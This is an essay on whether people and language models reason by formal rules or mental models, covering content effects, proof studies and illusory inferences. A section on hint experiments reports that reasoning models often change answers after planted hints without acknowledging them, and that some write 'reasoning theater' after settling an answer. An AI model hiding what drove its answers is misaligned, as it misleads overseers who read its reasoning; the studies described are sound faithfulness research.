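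Each process can also reproduce the steps of the other. A system of formal rules could write the three models of "A or B, or both" as one sentence, "A and not B, or B and not A, or A and B", and work through the possibilities one by one. Crossing out a model then amounts to applying the rule that eliminates "or". Conversely, a reasoner with models can make a supposition by building a model in which it holds. If that model conflicts with the premises, combining them gives the null model and the reasoner rejects the supposition, as in line 6 of the proof.

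Keith Stenning and Peter Yule (1997) constructed equivalent accounts of syllogisms based on rules, on circles that stand for sets, and on mental models. Marilyn Ford (1995) argued that some people solve syllogisms by substituting one term for another in a sentence and never use models. Johnson-Laird replied that her substitution rules are equivalent to a model-based procedure that he and Bruno Bara had published in 1984. A person who crosses out a word on paper could be changing either a sentence or a mental model.

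In 1978, during the debate about whether mental images are more like pictures or sentences, the psychologist John Anderson argued that a theory with one kind of representation can match the predictions of a theory with another, provided the theorist can choose freely how the mind processes that representation. If he is right, experiments on behavior can distinguish between theories that commit to specifics, such as a fixed set of rules or a limit on how many models people can hold in mind, but not between rules in general and models in general.

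The current model theory no longer accepts the same conclusions as rule theories built on standard logic, because the inferences it treats as necessary differ from those valid in that logic. Inferences such as "It is cold or cloudy, so it is possibly cold" therefore distinguish the two, though someone could devise new rules to fit them.

In *Against logical form* (2010), Johnson-Laird argues that the formal approach as a whole is probably impossible to refute, because a theorist can always change the rules. But he says the model theory would be refuted if inferences that need several models turned out to be easier than inferences of the same kind that need only one. This test is useful only if we can say in advance how many models a problem needs. Rips complained that the 1991 theory was too vague for anyone to see where its predictions came from, and Cosmides and Tooby agreed.

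Some researchers in the debate thought the mind might use both formal rules and mental models. Braine titled a 1993 commentary *Mental models cannot exclude mental logic and make little sense without it*, but conceded a year later that "much reasoning does use mental models".

### Errors and difficulty

Rips's theory and Johnson-Laird's differ most clearly in the mistakes they predict. In Rips's theory, a person who lacks a rule misses a conclusion or guesses, so mistakes should vary. The model theory predicts that most people will make the same mistake on certain problems, and they do in the illusory inferences that a later section describes. Rips suggested that people may also have some faulty rules. Johnson-Laird objects that nobody has stated a set of faulty rules that predicts when the illusions occur, and that such rules might be inconsistent. The first objection is stronger, because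 a psychological theory can allow people to be inconsistent.

The theories also differ about what makes an inference difficult, which is the number and availability of the steps in a proof according to formal-rule theories and the number of models according to the model theory. Braine and his colleagues (1984) asked people to rate the difficulty of many inferences, used the ratings to estimate how accessible each rule was, and then predicted the ratings from those estimates with a satisfactory fit. Johnson-Laird and his colleagues later used a program to count the models that each inference required, and these counts correlated with the ratings just as well, without any estimates from the data. Luca Bonatti objected that this way of counting was inconsistent with how the theory normally uses models. Only problems for which the two measures give different predictions can settle the matter,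 and the section on working memory discusses them.

### Content and the problem of logical form

In 1966 Peter Wason showed people four cards marked A, B, 2 and 3, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. He asked which cards they needed to turn over to test the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 2 on the other. The right choice is the A and the 3, because an A on the back of the 3 would break the rule. Most people chose the A alone, or the A and the 2. Many more people choose correctly when the rule is familiar. If the cards stand for people in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older, they check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

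The two versions have the same form, so a purely formal rule should work equally well on both. Cosmides and Tooby took such results as evidence that people use specialized procedures, including one for social rules, alongside a few logical rules. They also argued that content is just as much of a problem for mental models. Any general theory has to explain what people add to the premises from their own knowledge. Neither rule theorists nor model theorists could predict this, so both explained content effects after the fact. Johnson-Laird similarly objected that nobody has listed all the specialized procedures or said which problems trigger each one.

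His own answer is that knowledge affects which models people build, the process he calls modulation. Consider this inference:

*If she played an instrument, then it was not the flute. She did play the flute. Therefore, she played no instrument.*

The inference has the form of modus tollens, and formal rules can prove it, but people tend to reject it because they know that a flute is a musical instrument. In the model theory, this knowledge rules out the possibility of having a flute without having an instrument. The conditional then refers only to possibilities without a flute, the second premise contradicts all of them, and nothing follows.

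A defender of rules can say that the conditional has a different logical form than it appears to. But to find that form, people would have to use what they know about flutes to work out the possibilities, and they could then reason from those directly. A defender could also say that the inference leaves out a premise everyone knows, that anyone who played a flute played a musical instrument. But adding this premise makes the premises contradict each other, so one can use the rules to prove both that she played an instrument and that she didn't. Johnson-Laird sees no obvious way for rule theories to block the absurd conclusion.

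He and his colleagues tested a similar effect on 100 Italian high-school graduates, who had to say which of two opposite conclusions followed from the premises. With neutral content, 75% of their choices were the conclusion that formal rules can prove. The figure was 81% with helpful content and 54% when knowledge conflicted with the inference. One problem of the last kind stated that Pat was in Rio or in Brazil and that she was not in Brazil. Formal rules can prove from these premises that she was in Rio.

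This shows that people don't apply a rule to the form of the sentences alone. It is weaker evidence against rules that also draw on knowledge. With only two answers to choose from, 54% is close to guessing, and we would expect people to guess if they could prove both answers or if they found that nothing followed.

Relations such as "taller than" raise a further difficulty for formal rules. To infer that Ann is taller than Cath because Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Cath, a rule system needs an extra premise, called a meaning postulate, stating that "taller than" carries over in this way. When told that Ann is a blood relative of Beth and Beth is a blood relative of Chris, many people conclude that Ann is a blood relative of Chris, which doesn't follow, because Ann and Chris could be Beth's parents. Fewer people drew the conclusion when Geoffrey Goodwin and Johnson-Laird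 reminded them that marriage also creates relations. If people reasoned by formal rules, they should draw it either always or never, depending on whether they had a meaning postulate for "blood relative".

Seating arrangements are a harder case for formal rules. Along one side of a table, if Philip is to the right of James and James is to the right of Thomas, then Philip is to the right of Thomas. At a small round table, Philip may instead be opposite Thomas. As the round table gets larger, the inference holds for three people but not four, then for four but not five, and so on. Johnson-Laird concludes that a rule system would need infinitely many meaning postulates.

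That conclusion seems too strong. One could define a person as being to your right if they sit less than halfway around the table in that direction. At a round table with four seats, two places to the right is exactly opposite, so the inference already fails for three people. With six seats it works for three people and fails for four. The same definition covers a round table with any number of seats. The argument does still show that the reasoner has to know about the table, which the sentences don't mention.

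### Programs that translate prose into logic

Johnson-Laird supported his case by pointing out in 2010 that no program could recover the logical form of everyday inferences, and *Logic, probability, and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, Khemlani and Goodwin, 2015) repeated the point. PSYCOP, for example, cannot read English, so its users have to type in the logical form of each premise. The claim was true then but no longer is. Language models can translate ordinary prose into logical notation, and researchers have connected them to theorem provers, programs that do the deduction. The translations are sometimes wrong, and no known algorithm is sure to get them right, but people also misread premises.

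Such a system can also handle the flute example. The language model can add the premise that flutes are musical instruments, and the theorem prover can detect that the premises contradict each other. Detecting the contradiction was one of the steps Johnson-Laird thought would be hard for rule-based theories.

His broader point still holds, however. Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen argue that recovering logical form requires reasoning. Johnson-Laird saw a danger of circularity in this, because a rule theory would have to find the logical form of the premises of that reasoning too. A language model connected to a theorem prover avoids this circularity only if the language model can translate the premises into logical form without using formal rules. If it can, much of deciding what the premises allow happens before any formal rule applies, which is close to what Johnson-Laird has always said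 about people.

### Do language models ignore content?

A precise version of the content test is available for language models. For any rule, such as modus ponens, *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* considers every text x from which the rule allows a conclusion y, and asks whether

P(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is a small number that measures how imperfectly the language model follows the rule. The condition also has to hold after changes to x that make no logical difference, such as new names. A perfect rule follower would have a δ of zero. The paper argues that training on text does nothing to guarantee this, and that what looks like logic in a language model is a regularity it picked up from the data. But a low δ would not show that a language model used rules, since constructing possibilities would give the same answers, and a high δ would not set it apart from people, who also respond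 to content.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, compared people with language models that are now several generations old: DeepMind's Chinchilla, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. They wrote new problems so that the language models could not have seen them in training. In one task, people and language models judged whether syllogisms were valid. An earlier study had found that people called invalid syllogisms valid about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias in people and in every language model they tested. All were more accurate when the logically correct answer matched common beliefs about the world. Problems that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the language models.

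On Wason's task, people did no better than chance overall, although those who took longer did better. The language models were generally more accurate. Like people, they did better when the rule was realistic, though this effect was clear for only three models and borderline for the other two. On a simpler task, completing sentences such as "if puddles are bigger than seas, then...", content had no significant effect on accuracy for people or language models.

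These results are hard to explain as the work of a system that only applies formal rules, but they don't show that the language models ignored logical form. When nonsense words replaced the nouns in the syllogisms, the models' answers still depended partly on whether the argument was valid. Some models did better on Wason's task with nonsense nouns than with arbitrary real ones, which would be surprising if they relied only on familiar content. A system could also have logical rules but give wrong answers because its expectations about the world interfere with them. Defenders of mental logic explain the same errors in people this way.

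Language models can also learn logical rules from examples. In the task used in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, people or language models see sets of one to five objects that vary in size, color and shape, and have to work out what makes an object "wudsy". The answer might be "blue or small, but not both" or "the only medium-sized object in its set". After each set they learn which objects were wudsy. The language models and programs with built-in logical concepts made different predictions about which rules a learner would arrive at, so the language models were probably not running those programs internally.

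The paper leaves open what the language models had learned. They may have learned concepts resembling "and" and "or" that work only for some subjects or are partly sensitive to content. Such concepts would be logical in a loose sense but would not be formal rules.

### What a formal proof shows

Language models now also write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Some of these proofs settle problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve. A Lean proof is completely formal, because each step has to be an instance of a rule and the computer checks it without using the meanings of the symbols.

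But the checker tests only the finished proof, so it gives no evidence about how the language model found it. Johnson-Laird explains that, even in the logic of "and", "or" and "not", the time it takes to find a proof grows exponentially with the length of the premises, while checking a given proof is much quicker. A language model connected to Lean can guess a proof and have Lean check it, and the guesses might come from formal rules, from models of the problem, or from similarities to proofs in its training data. Human mathematicians often see why a theorem is true before they can write out a proof, so their formal proofs need not come from formal rules either.

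The proofs show that a language model can produce long texts that obey formal rules. How much we can infer from this about the language model depends on how many attempts it needed. If most of its attempts pass, it has learned something that agrees closely with the rules, but if one in thousands passes, much of the success comes from the checker rejecting the rest. Another useful test would be to replace the familiar names in a problem with meaningless ones and see whether the model does as well. This change makes no difference to Lean but would to a system that depends on content.

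### Pattern matching in people and machines

The third answer is that language models reason by matching a problem to patterns they have seen before. Studdiford and Lupyan defend this answer but deny that it makes language models inferior to people. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with a choice of two endings. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. In another, the soup is on the table instead.

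People chose the right ending only 71% of the time, and language models tended to make the same mistakes. Gemma-4-12b, a small Google model whose answers were the closest to people's, was right 61% of the time, and its accuracy across scenario types correlated strongly with people's (r = 0.89). Small changes in content had a large effect on people's answers. When Ali turned on the stove while coffee was on the table, 79% of people said the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said so when the coffee was replaced with stew. In a second experiment, people who made a mistake on a problem tended to make it again later, so carelessness does not explain the results.

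Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and language models respond to the whole situation a problem brings to mind, rather than to an abstract structure underlying it. Their experiments on the internal workings of language models, described in a later section, support this conclusion for the models. The conclusion seriously challenges mental logic, at least as an account of everyday judgment.

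It is less of a challenge to Johnson-Laird's theory. They argue against the view that people use abstract models of the world that work the same way whatever the objects are, whereas in Johnson-Laird's theory people build models partly from what they know about the objects. A reader who learns that Ali turned on the stove may well assume that he did it to heat the stew, and build a model in which the stew is on the stove. That reader would correctly answer "warmer", but from the wrong model. The experiment does not rule this out, because the scenarios give readers no other reason why the stove is mentioned.

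More capable language models made fewer mistakes. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was right 90% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 87%, both better than people and less like them. Studdiford and Lupyan think the simplest explanation is that these systems match patterns better than people do, not that their representations are more abstract. This is a guess, because they did not examine the inner workings of either system. One would also expect high accuracy from a system that built the right mental models.

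They accept that pattern matching is a poor way to do syllogisms and arithmetic. In their view, people succeed at these by using diagrams, pencil and paper, and procedures they learned at school. A person can follow a rule one written line at a time even if nothing in their head works by rules. Language models may do the same when they write a chain of thought, in which case the rules would be in the written steps.

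## What a written chain of thought can show

If a language model's rules are in its written steps, reading those steps is one way to find out how it reasons. Psychologists have long studied people's intermediate steps for the same reason, and Johnson-Laird has helped devise a procedure for examining programs.

### A three-step test

Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2023), in *What Should Replace the Turing Test?*, propose testing whether a program reasons as people do by treating it as a participant in a psychology experiment. This would replace Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a program and tries to tell which is which. Chatbots pass Turing's test, but passing it reveals little about how they reach their answers.

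The tester first gives the program problems on which people's judgments depart from standard logic, such as whether "it is cold or cloudy" implies "possibly it is cold". If the program's judgments differ significantly from people's, it doesn't reason like a person and the test ends. Otherwise, the tester goes on to the second step.

This first step tests whether a program reasons like a person, not whether it uses mental models. A program that listed every possibility the premises allow and checked each conclusion against the full list would rely entirely on possibilities, yet it would fail the test on any problem where most people overlook one. A language model could also pass without using mental models, by repeating verdicts from its training text. Small experiments often miss real differences between programs and people, so a careless tester would pass more programs than a careful one.

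The second step is to ask the program about its own reasoning. Johnson-Laird and Ragni's example is whether "Ann is intelligent" implies that she is intelligent or rich, or both. If the program rejects this inference, as people tend to, the tester asks why. A human-like answer would be that nothing in the premise supports the possibility that Ann is rich.

A language model's explanation of its answer is weak evidence of how it reached that answer. The article is freely available online, so the question and the approved answer may both be in the training text. A new question would avoid that problem, but a more basic one would remain, because the network produces the explanation by predicting more text from the conversation so far. A good predictor could write a plausible reason for a "no" regardless of how it reached that answer.

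The third step is to examine the program's source code for the main components of programs that simulate human reasoning: an intuitive system for quick inferences, a deliberative system that can withdraw conclusions, and a system for modulation. Johnson-Laird and Ragni say that finding these would be decisive. If the program relies on deep learning, they call the answer "equivocal", at least until another algorithm can explain how the program reasons. A language model's code specifies the network's arithmetic, which would be the same whether the network had learned to build models, apply rules, or do neither. The difference would be in the strengths of its connections, which a later section discusses.

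### People who think aloud

The second step would be more informative if the program gave its account while it worked rather than afterwards. Psychologists get such accounts from people by asking them to think aloud. *Strategies and Tactics in Sentential Reasoning* (Yang, van der Henst and Johnson-Laird, 2000) describes the experiment that included the marble problem in the first section, and *Strategies in sentential reasoning* (2002) reports it more fully. Eight Princeton undergraduates with no training in logic each solved twelve such problems correctly while a camera recorded what they said, wrote and drew.

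The researchers sorted what the participants did into five strategies. Three were described in the first section: drawing the possibilities in rows, building a chain of conditionals, and following the consequences of a supposition or a single fact. The fourth was to combine two premises into a new compound statement and then combine that with another premise. The fifth, which appeared only in later experiments, was to join the premises into one long statement and draw the conclusion from that.

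The row diagrams look like mental models on paper. The chains and the long statements look more like formal rules, because the reasoner rewrites sentences and links them by their form. The other two strategies could involve either models or rules. One participant had to decide whether there was a blue marble if there was no pink one. He crossed out "pink" and then "black" in the premises, circled "gray", and concluded that there was a blue marble. He may have been eliminating possibilities or applying the rule for eliminating "or" in Rips's theory.

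Yang and colleagues argue that all five strategies depend on mental models, and their best evidence comes from the strategy that seems to depend on them least. When people joined premises into a long statement, the result was often invalid, but in one experiment it was compatible with the mental models of the premises 82% of the time. There would be no reason to expect this if people had been manipulating symbols without regard to their meaning. The chains provide similar evidence. To prove "if A then D", some people built a chain from D to A, which proves only the converse. The mistake makes sense if they had a single intuitive model containing both A and D, since such a model doesn't show which implies the other.

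The wording of the problems also affected which strategy students chose. Twenty students solved four problems stated with "or" and four logically equivalent ones stated with "if". They drew diagrams of the possibilities for 56% of the "or" problems and 23% of the "if" problems. This counts against a theory in which everyone applies the same fixed procedure, which is how Yang and colleagues read Rips, but not against every theory that includes rules. Morris and Schunn (2002), in *Logical Strategery*, proposed that rules and models are competing strategies and that each existing theory describes one of them.

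Thinking aloud can't settle that dispute because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the recordings did not reveal the mechanisms behind each step. They did find that what people put on paper was related to the conclusions they reached. When 24 students had to draw their own conclusions, those who relied mainly on diagrams ended with a list of alternatives joined by "or" on 63% of the problems they solved that way, compared with 11% for students who relied on other strategies.

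### The same problems given to language models

Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*, gave the twelve marble problems to five language models and asked them to think aloud. Three were versions of Meta's Llama 2, and the others were Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, a further-trained version of a Mistral model. Each model answered every problem five times, for a total of 300 responses. Two annotators independently labeled the strategies in each response and judged whether the reasoning was sound, meaning it followed logically from the premises. They agreed almost perfectly.

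The table shows how often each strategy occurred, as a percentage of all the strategies that the people or the language model used.

| Strategy | Resembles | People | Llama 2 70B | Mistral-7B | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram of possibilities | Models | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Following a supposition | Either | 21 | 42 | 38 | 55 |
| Compound statements | Either | 19 | 3 | 38 | 9 |
| Chain of conditionals | Rules | 25 | 47 | 11 | 17 |
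| One long statement | Rules | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Symbols | Rules or models | 0 | 6 | 9 | 17 |

The strategy that people used most, drawing diagrams, never appeared in the language models' responses. Mondorf and Plank suggest that this is because people had pencil and paper. That can't be the whole explanation, because the diagrams were mostly rows of color words, which a language model could easily write.

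The last row covers a strategy that the study of people did not report. Some responses translated the premises into logical notation and worked on the formulas, which is as close as text can get to showing the use of formal rules. But Mondorf and Plank put truth tables in the same category, and a truth table goes through possibilities by listing every combination of true and false. The figures for this row therefore can't be evidence for either side.

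All five models performed about as well as guessing, with right answers in 40% to 57% of responses. Sound reasoning correlated only moderately with correct answers (r = 0.45). Llama 2 70B was right 57% of the time and reasoned soundly 32% of the time, so at least a quarter of its responses reached the right answer by unsound reasoning. In a few other responses, the reasoning was sound but the final answer was wrong.

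To show that there is either a pink marble or a black one, but not both, a reasoner has to consider what happens with a pink marble and what happens without one. The language models often showed only that a pink marble ruled out a black one. People made the same mistake in the original study. We would expect this mistake from a reasoner who considers one possibility and neglects the other, but it could also come from applying the rule for "if" once instead of twice.

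These models date from 2023 and were weak reasoners even then, so the study describes how poor reasoning looked in their text. It is better evidence about the method of labeling strategies in written reasoning. Two people could label the strategies reliably, but for most responses the labels did not show whether the underlying process used rules or possibilities.

### Sound steps, bad plans and missing cases

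*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022), an earlier study, checked written reasoning one step at a time. It generated small invented worlds in which, for example, every wumpus belongs to some other made-up category, and the language model had to decide whether a statement about one creature was true. Each answer needed one, three or five uses of modus ponens. The prompt contained eight worked examples, and a program translated the model's sentences back into logic to check them.

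OpenAI's InstructGPT mostly wrote valid steps. On the longest problems about invented creatures, 93% of its steps followed directly from what came before. But when several valid steps were available, it often took one that led away from the answer, and the further it went, the less likely it was to come back. If asked to show that Fae the cat is not herbivorous, such a system might correctly derive that Fae is a mammal and then a vertebrate, but never return to what carnivores eat. Rips avoided this problem in PSYCOP by letting the program work backwards from the conclusion.

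A series of valid steps without a plan may not show that the language model was applying formal rules, even if it looks like the output of a rule system with poor control. The eight worked examples in the prompt applied modus ponens one step at a time, so the model may only have been copying their format. It also did much better when the categories were real and the statements about them true, which a purely formal rule would not explain.

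Saparov and other colleagues followed this up in 2023 with a wider range of rules. They found that four language models needed worked examples of proof by cases before they would use it. Proof by cases shows that a conclusion follows from "A or B" by deriving it first from A and then from B. It is the form of written proof closest to examining each possibility separately, so its absence suggested that those models did not do this unprompted. The limit did not last, since the mathematical proofs that language models now write require dividing problems into cases.

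Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) later coded many more kinds of behavior in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They took 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, such as working forward from known facts and checking individual steps. They had GPT-4.1 mark these elements in about 192,000 traces from 18 models, and in 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud about 30 problems that the language models also solved. Nearly every element that people used also appeared in the language models' text. People commented more on their own abilities and circumstances, while the language models organized their text into explicit sequences of steps far more often.

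When people got a problem wrong, their spoken reasoning was usually much less coherent than when they got it right. The language models' text was about as coherent either way, with a difference less than a quarter as large as in people. The models' checking of individual steps fell by 71% in failed attempts. Li and colleagues suggest that language models may produce locally consistent text by default, which hides failures from readers. People also leave well-practiced steps unsaid, so some of the differences between people and models may come from comparing speech with writing. The study's 28 elements don't include listing alternative possibilities, so it doesn't show how often language models do that.

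### Newer models

The gap between right answers and good reasoning persists in newer models, but its size varies greatly. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) reports results for five current models on 200 pairs of computer programs. The models had to predict what each program would output and write formal proofs about the pairs without feedback from the proof checker. The checker accepted 94% of the proofs from OpenAI's Sol, 55% from Anthropic's Opus and 40% from Alibaba's Qwen, although Qwen predicted both outputs correctly for more than 90% of the pairs. For Sol, correct predictions and acceptable proofs nearly always occurred together.

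In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked 24 models to write proofs in a simplified form of natural deduction, the kind of logic from which Rips and Braine drew their rules. On one of the easier tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded 35% of the time and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%. No model solved the hardest tasks. The models often wrote a faulty step in a proof and then rejected the same step when they saw it on its own.

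If a fixed rule both produced and judged each step in a chain of thought, the step and the judgment should agree. This inconsistency suggests that something else affects the text, perhaps the need to reach a given conclusion. It doesn't prove that the model isn't using rules, since a person who knows a rule can misapply it in a proof and spot the mistake later.

A similar result in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) needs more caution. The researchers collected answers in which a language model had taken a blatantly illogical shortcut without admitting it, then showed the model its own reasoning in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified an illogical step in all 13 of its cases. This was taken as a sign that the strongest models know when they are being illogical. But Claude also flagged 40 of the other 56 questions, so it would probably have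 flagged most of the 13 simply because it flagged most answers.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Text alone can't show whether a chain of thought is faithful. For example, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) has a coding label for reasoning that appears to have been worked out backwards from the answer. A judge applying that label has only the text to go on, and a skillful rationalization would look like ordinary reasoning.

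Researchers can test whether a chain of thought reports what influenced an answer by planting an influence themselves. They ask a language model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

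*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models. The hints included the opinion of a Stanford professor, a claim that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, and a leaked answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 70% of them. Across models, the rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across types of hint, it was lowest for the claim about an earlier conversation, at 36%.

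These percentages depend heavily on the procedure. The overall rate was 70% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. It was 83% when Young instead searched for keywords and had three other language models judge the unclear cases, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68% to 99%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% with Claude as the judge, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found, perhaps because Young worded the hints more explicitly. We can't say how faithful a given model is to within even 20 points, but every version of the experiment found reasoning models that left out what had changed their answers.

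The models also leave more out of their final answers than out of their chains of thought. By a rough keyword count, the chains of thought mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, and the answers shown to the user mentioned it in about 29%. This is a further reason to doubt the second step of Johnson-Laird and Ragni's test, because the account a language model gives the person asking may omit parts of its working.

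*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), however, argues that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still report the reasoning faithfully. It also points out the opposite error, which is to count a chain of thought as faithful because it mentions the hint while checking a finished answer, even though the hint may not have influenced the reasoning.

The hint experiments measure whether a chain of thought omits an influence. They provide little evidence about whether the method it describes is the real one, which matters for choosing between mental models and formal rules. Suppose that a language model lists possibilities and picks an answer from the list, but a professor's opinion made it leave one out. If it didn't mention the professor, it would fail the hint test, even though its text correctly showed that it had worked from possibilities. Another language model might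 pass by reporting that it followed the professor, then present a list of possibilities that it never used.

### Reporting the process and being part of it

A text can report a process or be part of one. A newspaper article about a chess match reports the match, while people playing chess by mail make their moves through their letters. A chain of thought is part of the process that produces an answer if the answer depends on it, even if it describes that process incompletely or inaccurately.

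Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering the text. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that the answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others. The deletion experiment in the first section showed that this dependence also varies between language models. Sometimes the written reasoning has no effect on the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a study that examined networks' internal activity and found that some models settle on an answer early and then go on writing out reasoning. The study's term for this is "reasoning theater".

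If a chain of thought is only a report, a list of possibilities in it is the same kind of evidence as a person's answer to "why did you say that?" It suggests a hypothesis that still has to be confirmed by the pattern of errors and difficulty. If the model's final answer depends on the list, we can conclude that the network and its text together used the possibilities to reach that answer. The text then serves as an external memory, as a later section discusses.

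Even then, the conclusion is about the combined system, and we would still not know how the network gets from one line to the next. Yang and colleagues met the same limit with their students. A network might write each row of a diagram by applying something like a rule, or write each line of a formal proof after working out internally what is possible.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitating people's step-by-step thinking is a form of reasoning because it can produce new information. This is plausible when the network uses the text it has written to reach an answer it might not have reached otherwise. But the argument applies equally to a system that imitates a logician's proof and one that imitates a student's diagram, so it doesn't settle whether language models apply formal rules or construct possibilities.

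The marble problem suggests a way to tell these apart, at least in the text. An experimenter could let a language model write out the two possibilities (blue, white and red in one row, brown alone in the other), then delete "red" and let the model continue. If the model then answered "no" when asked whether there must be a red marble if there is a blue one, it must have taken its answer from the rows, since the premises still imply "yes". A "yes" would be harder to interpret, because the model might have corrected the omission. The experimenter could make a similar change to one link in a chain of conditionals and compare how often each kind of change altered the answer.

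## Reasoning from a single model, and the errors it predicts

Mistakes can reveal more about how someone reasons when correct answers and written explanations don't settle the question. The model theory predicts that almost everyone will confidently make certain mistakes because of what they leave out of their mental models.

### What intuitive models leave out

According to the principle of truth, people by default represent only what is true. They build models of the possibilities a sentence allows, not the cases it rules out. Within each possibility, they represent the parts of the sentence that are true there and leave out the parts that are false.

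Suppose an engineer learns that a computer has a flaw in its memory, its software, or both. When asked to list the possibilities, people tend to give the three in the left-hand column.

| Intuitive model | Deliberative model |
|---|---|
| flaw in memory | flaw in memory, no flaw in software |
| flaw in software | no flaw in memory, flaw in software |
| flaw in memory, flaw in software | flaw in memory, flaw in software |

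According to Johnson-Laird and Ragni, people build intuitive models without holding intermediate results in working memory, but when they deliberate they can use working memory and so correct their intuitive errors. Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird (2000) suggest in *Illusions in modal reasoning* that people make "mental footnotes" about what is false but soon forget them.

The principle concerns falsity, not negative sentences. "There is a circle or else there isn't a triangle" has two intuitive models, one with a circle and one with no triangle. The second contains a negative because the negative clause is true there. If "or else" excludes both clauses being true, one clause is false in each model. Adding what follows from its falsity gives a first model with both a circle and a triangle, and a second with neither. The sentence therefore means that there is a circle if and only if there is a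 triangle, which hardly anyone notices.

Leaving out what is false saves working memory and usually causes no errors. The exceptions appeared when a program that simulates the theory built intuitive models that did not match the deliberative ones. The mismatch followed correctly from the theory, though it looked like a bug. The theory predicts that people will make mistakes, which psychologists call illusory inferences, on certain problems.

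### An ace that cannot be in the hand

Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird told participants that only one of these premises about a hand of cards was true:

1. There is a king in the hand or there is an ace, or both.
2. There is a queen in the hand or there is an ace, or both.
3. There is a jack in the hand or there is a ten, or both.

They then asked whether there could be an ace in the hand. Nearly everyone said yes. The intuitive models of the first premise include an ace, and so do those of the second. But an ace would make both premises true, and only one of them is. The deliberative models show what can be in the hand:

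| The one true premise | Cards that the two false premises rule out | Possible hands |
|---|---|---|
| King or ace | queen, ace, jack, ten | king |
| Queen or ace | king, ace, jack, ten | queen |
| Jack or ten | king, queen, ace | jack; ten; jack and ten |

None of the five hands contains an ace. If the question had been about a jack, people relying on intuitive models would have answered correctly, because a jack is possible. Experimenters use control problems like this, where neglecting what is false still leads to the right answer, to check that participants understand the task.

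Participants don't seem to ignore the statement that only one premise is true. When they think aloud, they treat the premises as alternatives. They make the same errors when "or else" joins the premises, and when the heading states that one premise is true and one is false. In some control problems, the premises would contradict each other if both were true, but participants don't treat them as contradictory.

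Johnson-Laird and a colleague measured the effect with problems about candy. In one experiment, 18 Princeton undergraduates read that only one of two statements was true: "You have the mints" and "You have the gumballs or the lollipops, but not both." They then had to say whether, if they had the mints, they could also have both the gumballs and the lollipops. They could, because if the first statement is true, the second must be false, and having both would make it false. Only 17% got this right, while everyone correctly answered a control problem in which each "or" allowed both alternatives.

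The premises of those problems differed, which might have affected the results, so the next experiment asked illusory and control questions about the same premises. Seventeen students answered 95% of the control questions correctly and 19% of the illusory ones. They were about equally confident on both, with average ratings above 5 on a scale of 1 to 7. The samples are small and come from one university, but the difference is too large to be sampling error.

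Such mistakes also occur outside the laboratory. A chemistry professor warned students that either they would get a zero if an absence was not excused, or else, if it was excused, their other work would count. He meant both statements to be true, but "or else" allows one of them to be false, so a student with an unexcused absence might not get a zero.

### What reduces the illusions

If people go wrong because they neglect what is false, making them think about it should help. Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird found that participants did much better when they checked their conclusions against the rule that only one premise was true, though even then only 57% of their conclusions were correct. In the candy experiment, similar instructions raised accuracy on the illusory questions from 13% to 38%, while accuracy fell from 16% to 8% in a group that did not receive them.

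More detailed instructions worked better on problems about beads. In one problem, exactly one of two statements is true: at least some plastic beads aren't red, or no plastic bead is red. In one experiment, 80% of participants said it was possible that no red bead is plastic. The correct answer is that it's impossible, because one of the statements must be false, and if either is false, some plastic beads are red.

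Each of two experiments tested 20 Princeton undergraduates before and after instructions. One group learned to check the case in which the first statement was true and the second false, while the other learned to check both that case and its reverse.

| Instructions | Illusory problems, before and after | Control problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Check one case | 33% → 65% | 93% → 79% |
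| Check both cases | 39% → 71% | 87% → 72% |

Instructions to check both cases eliminated the difference between illusory and control problems, but partly by making people worse at the control problems. Confusion alone would have pushed both scores towards 50%, the score expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. The score on illusory problems rose well above that, so the instructions must have helped people find the right answers.

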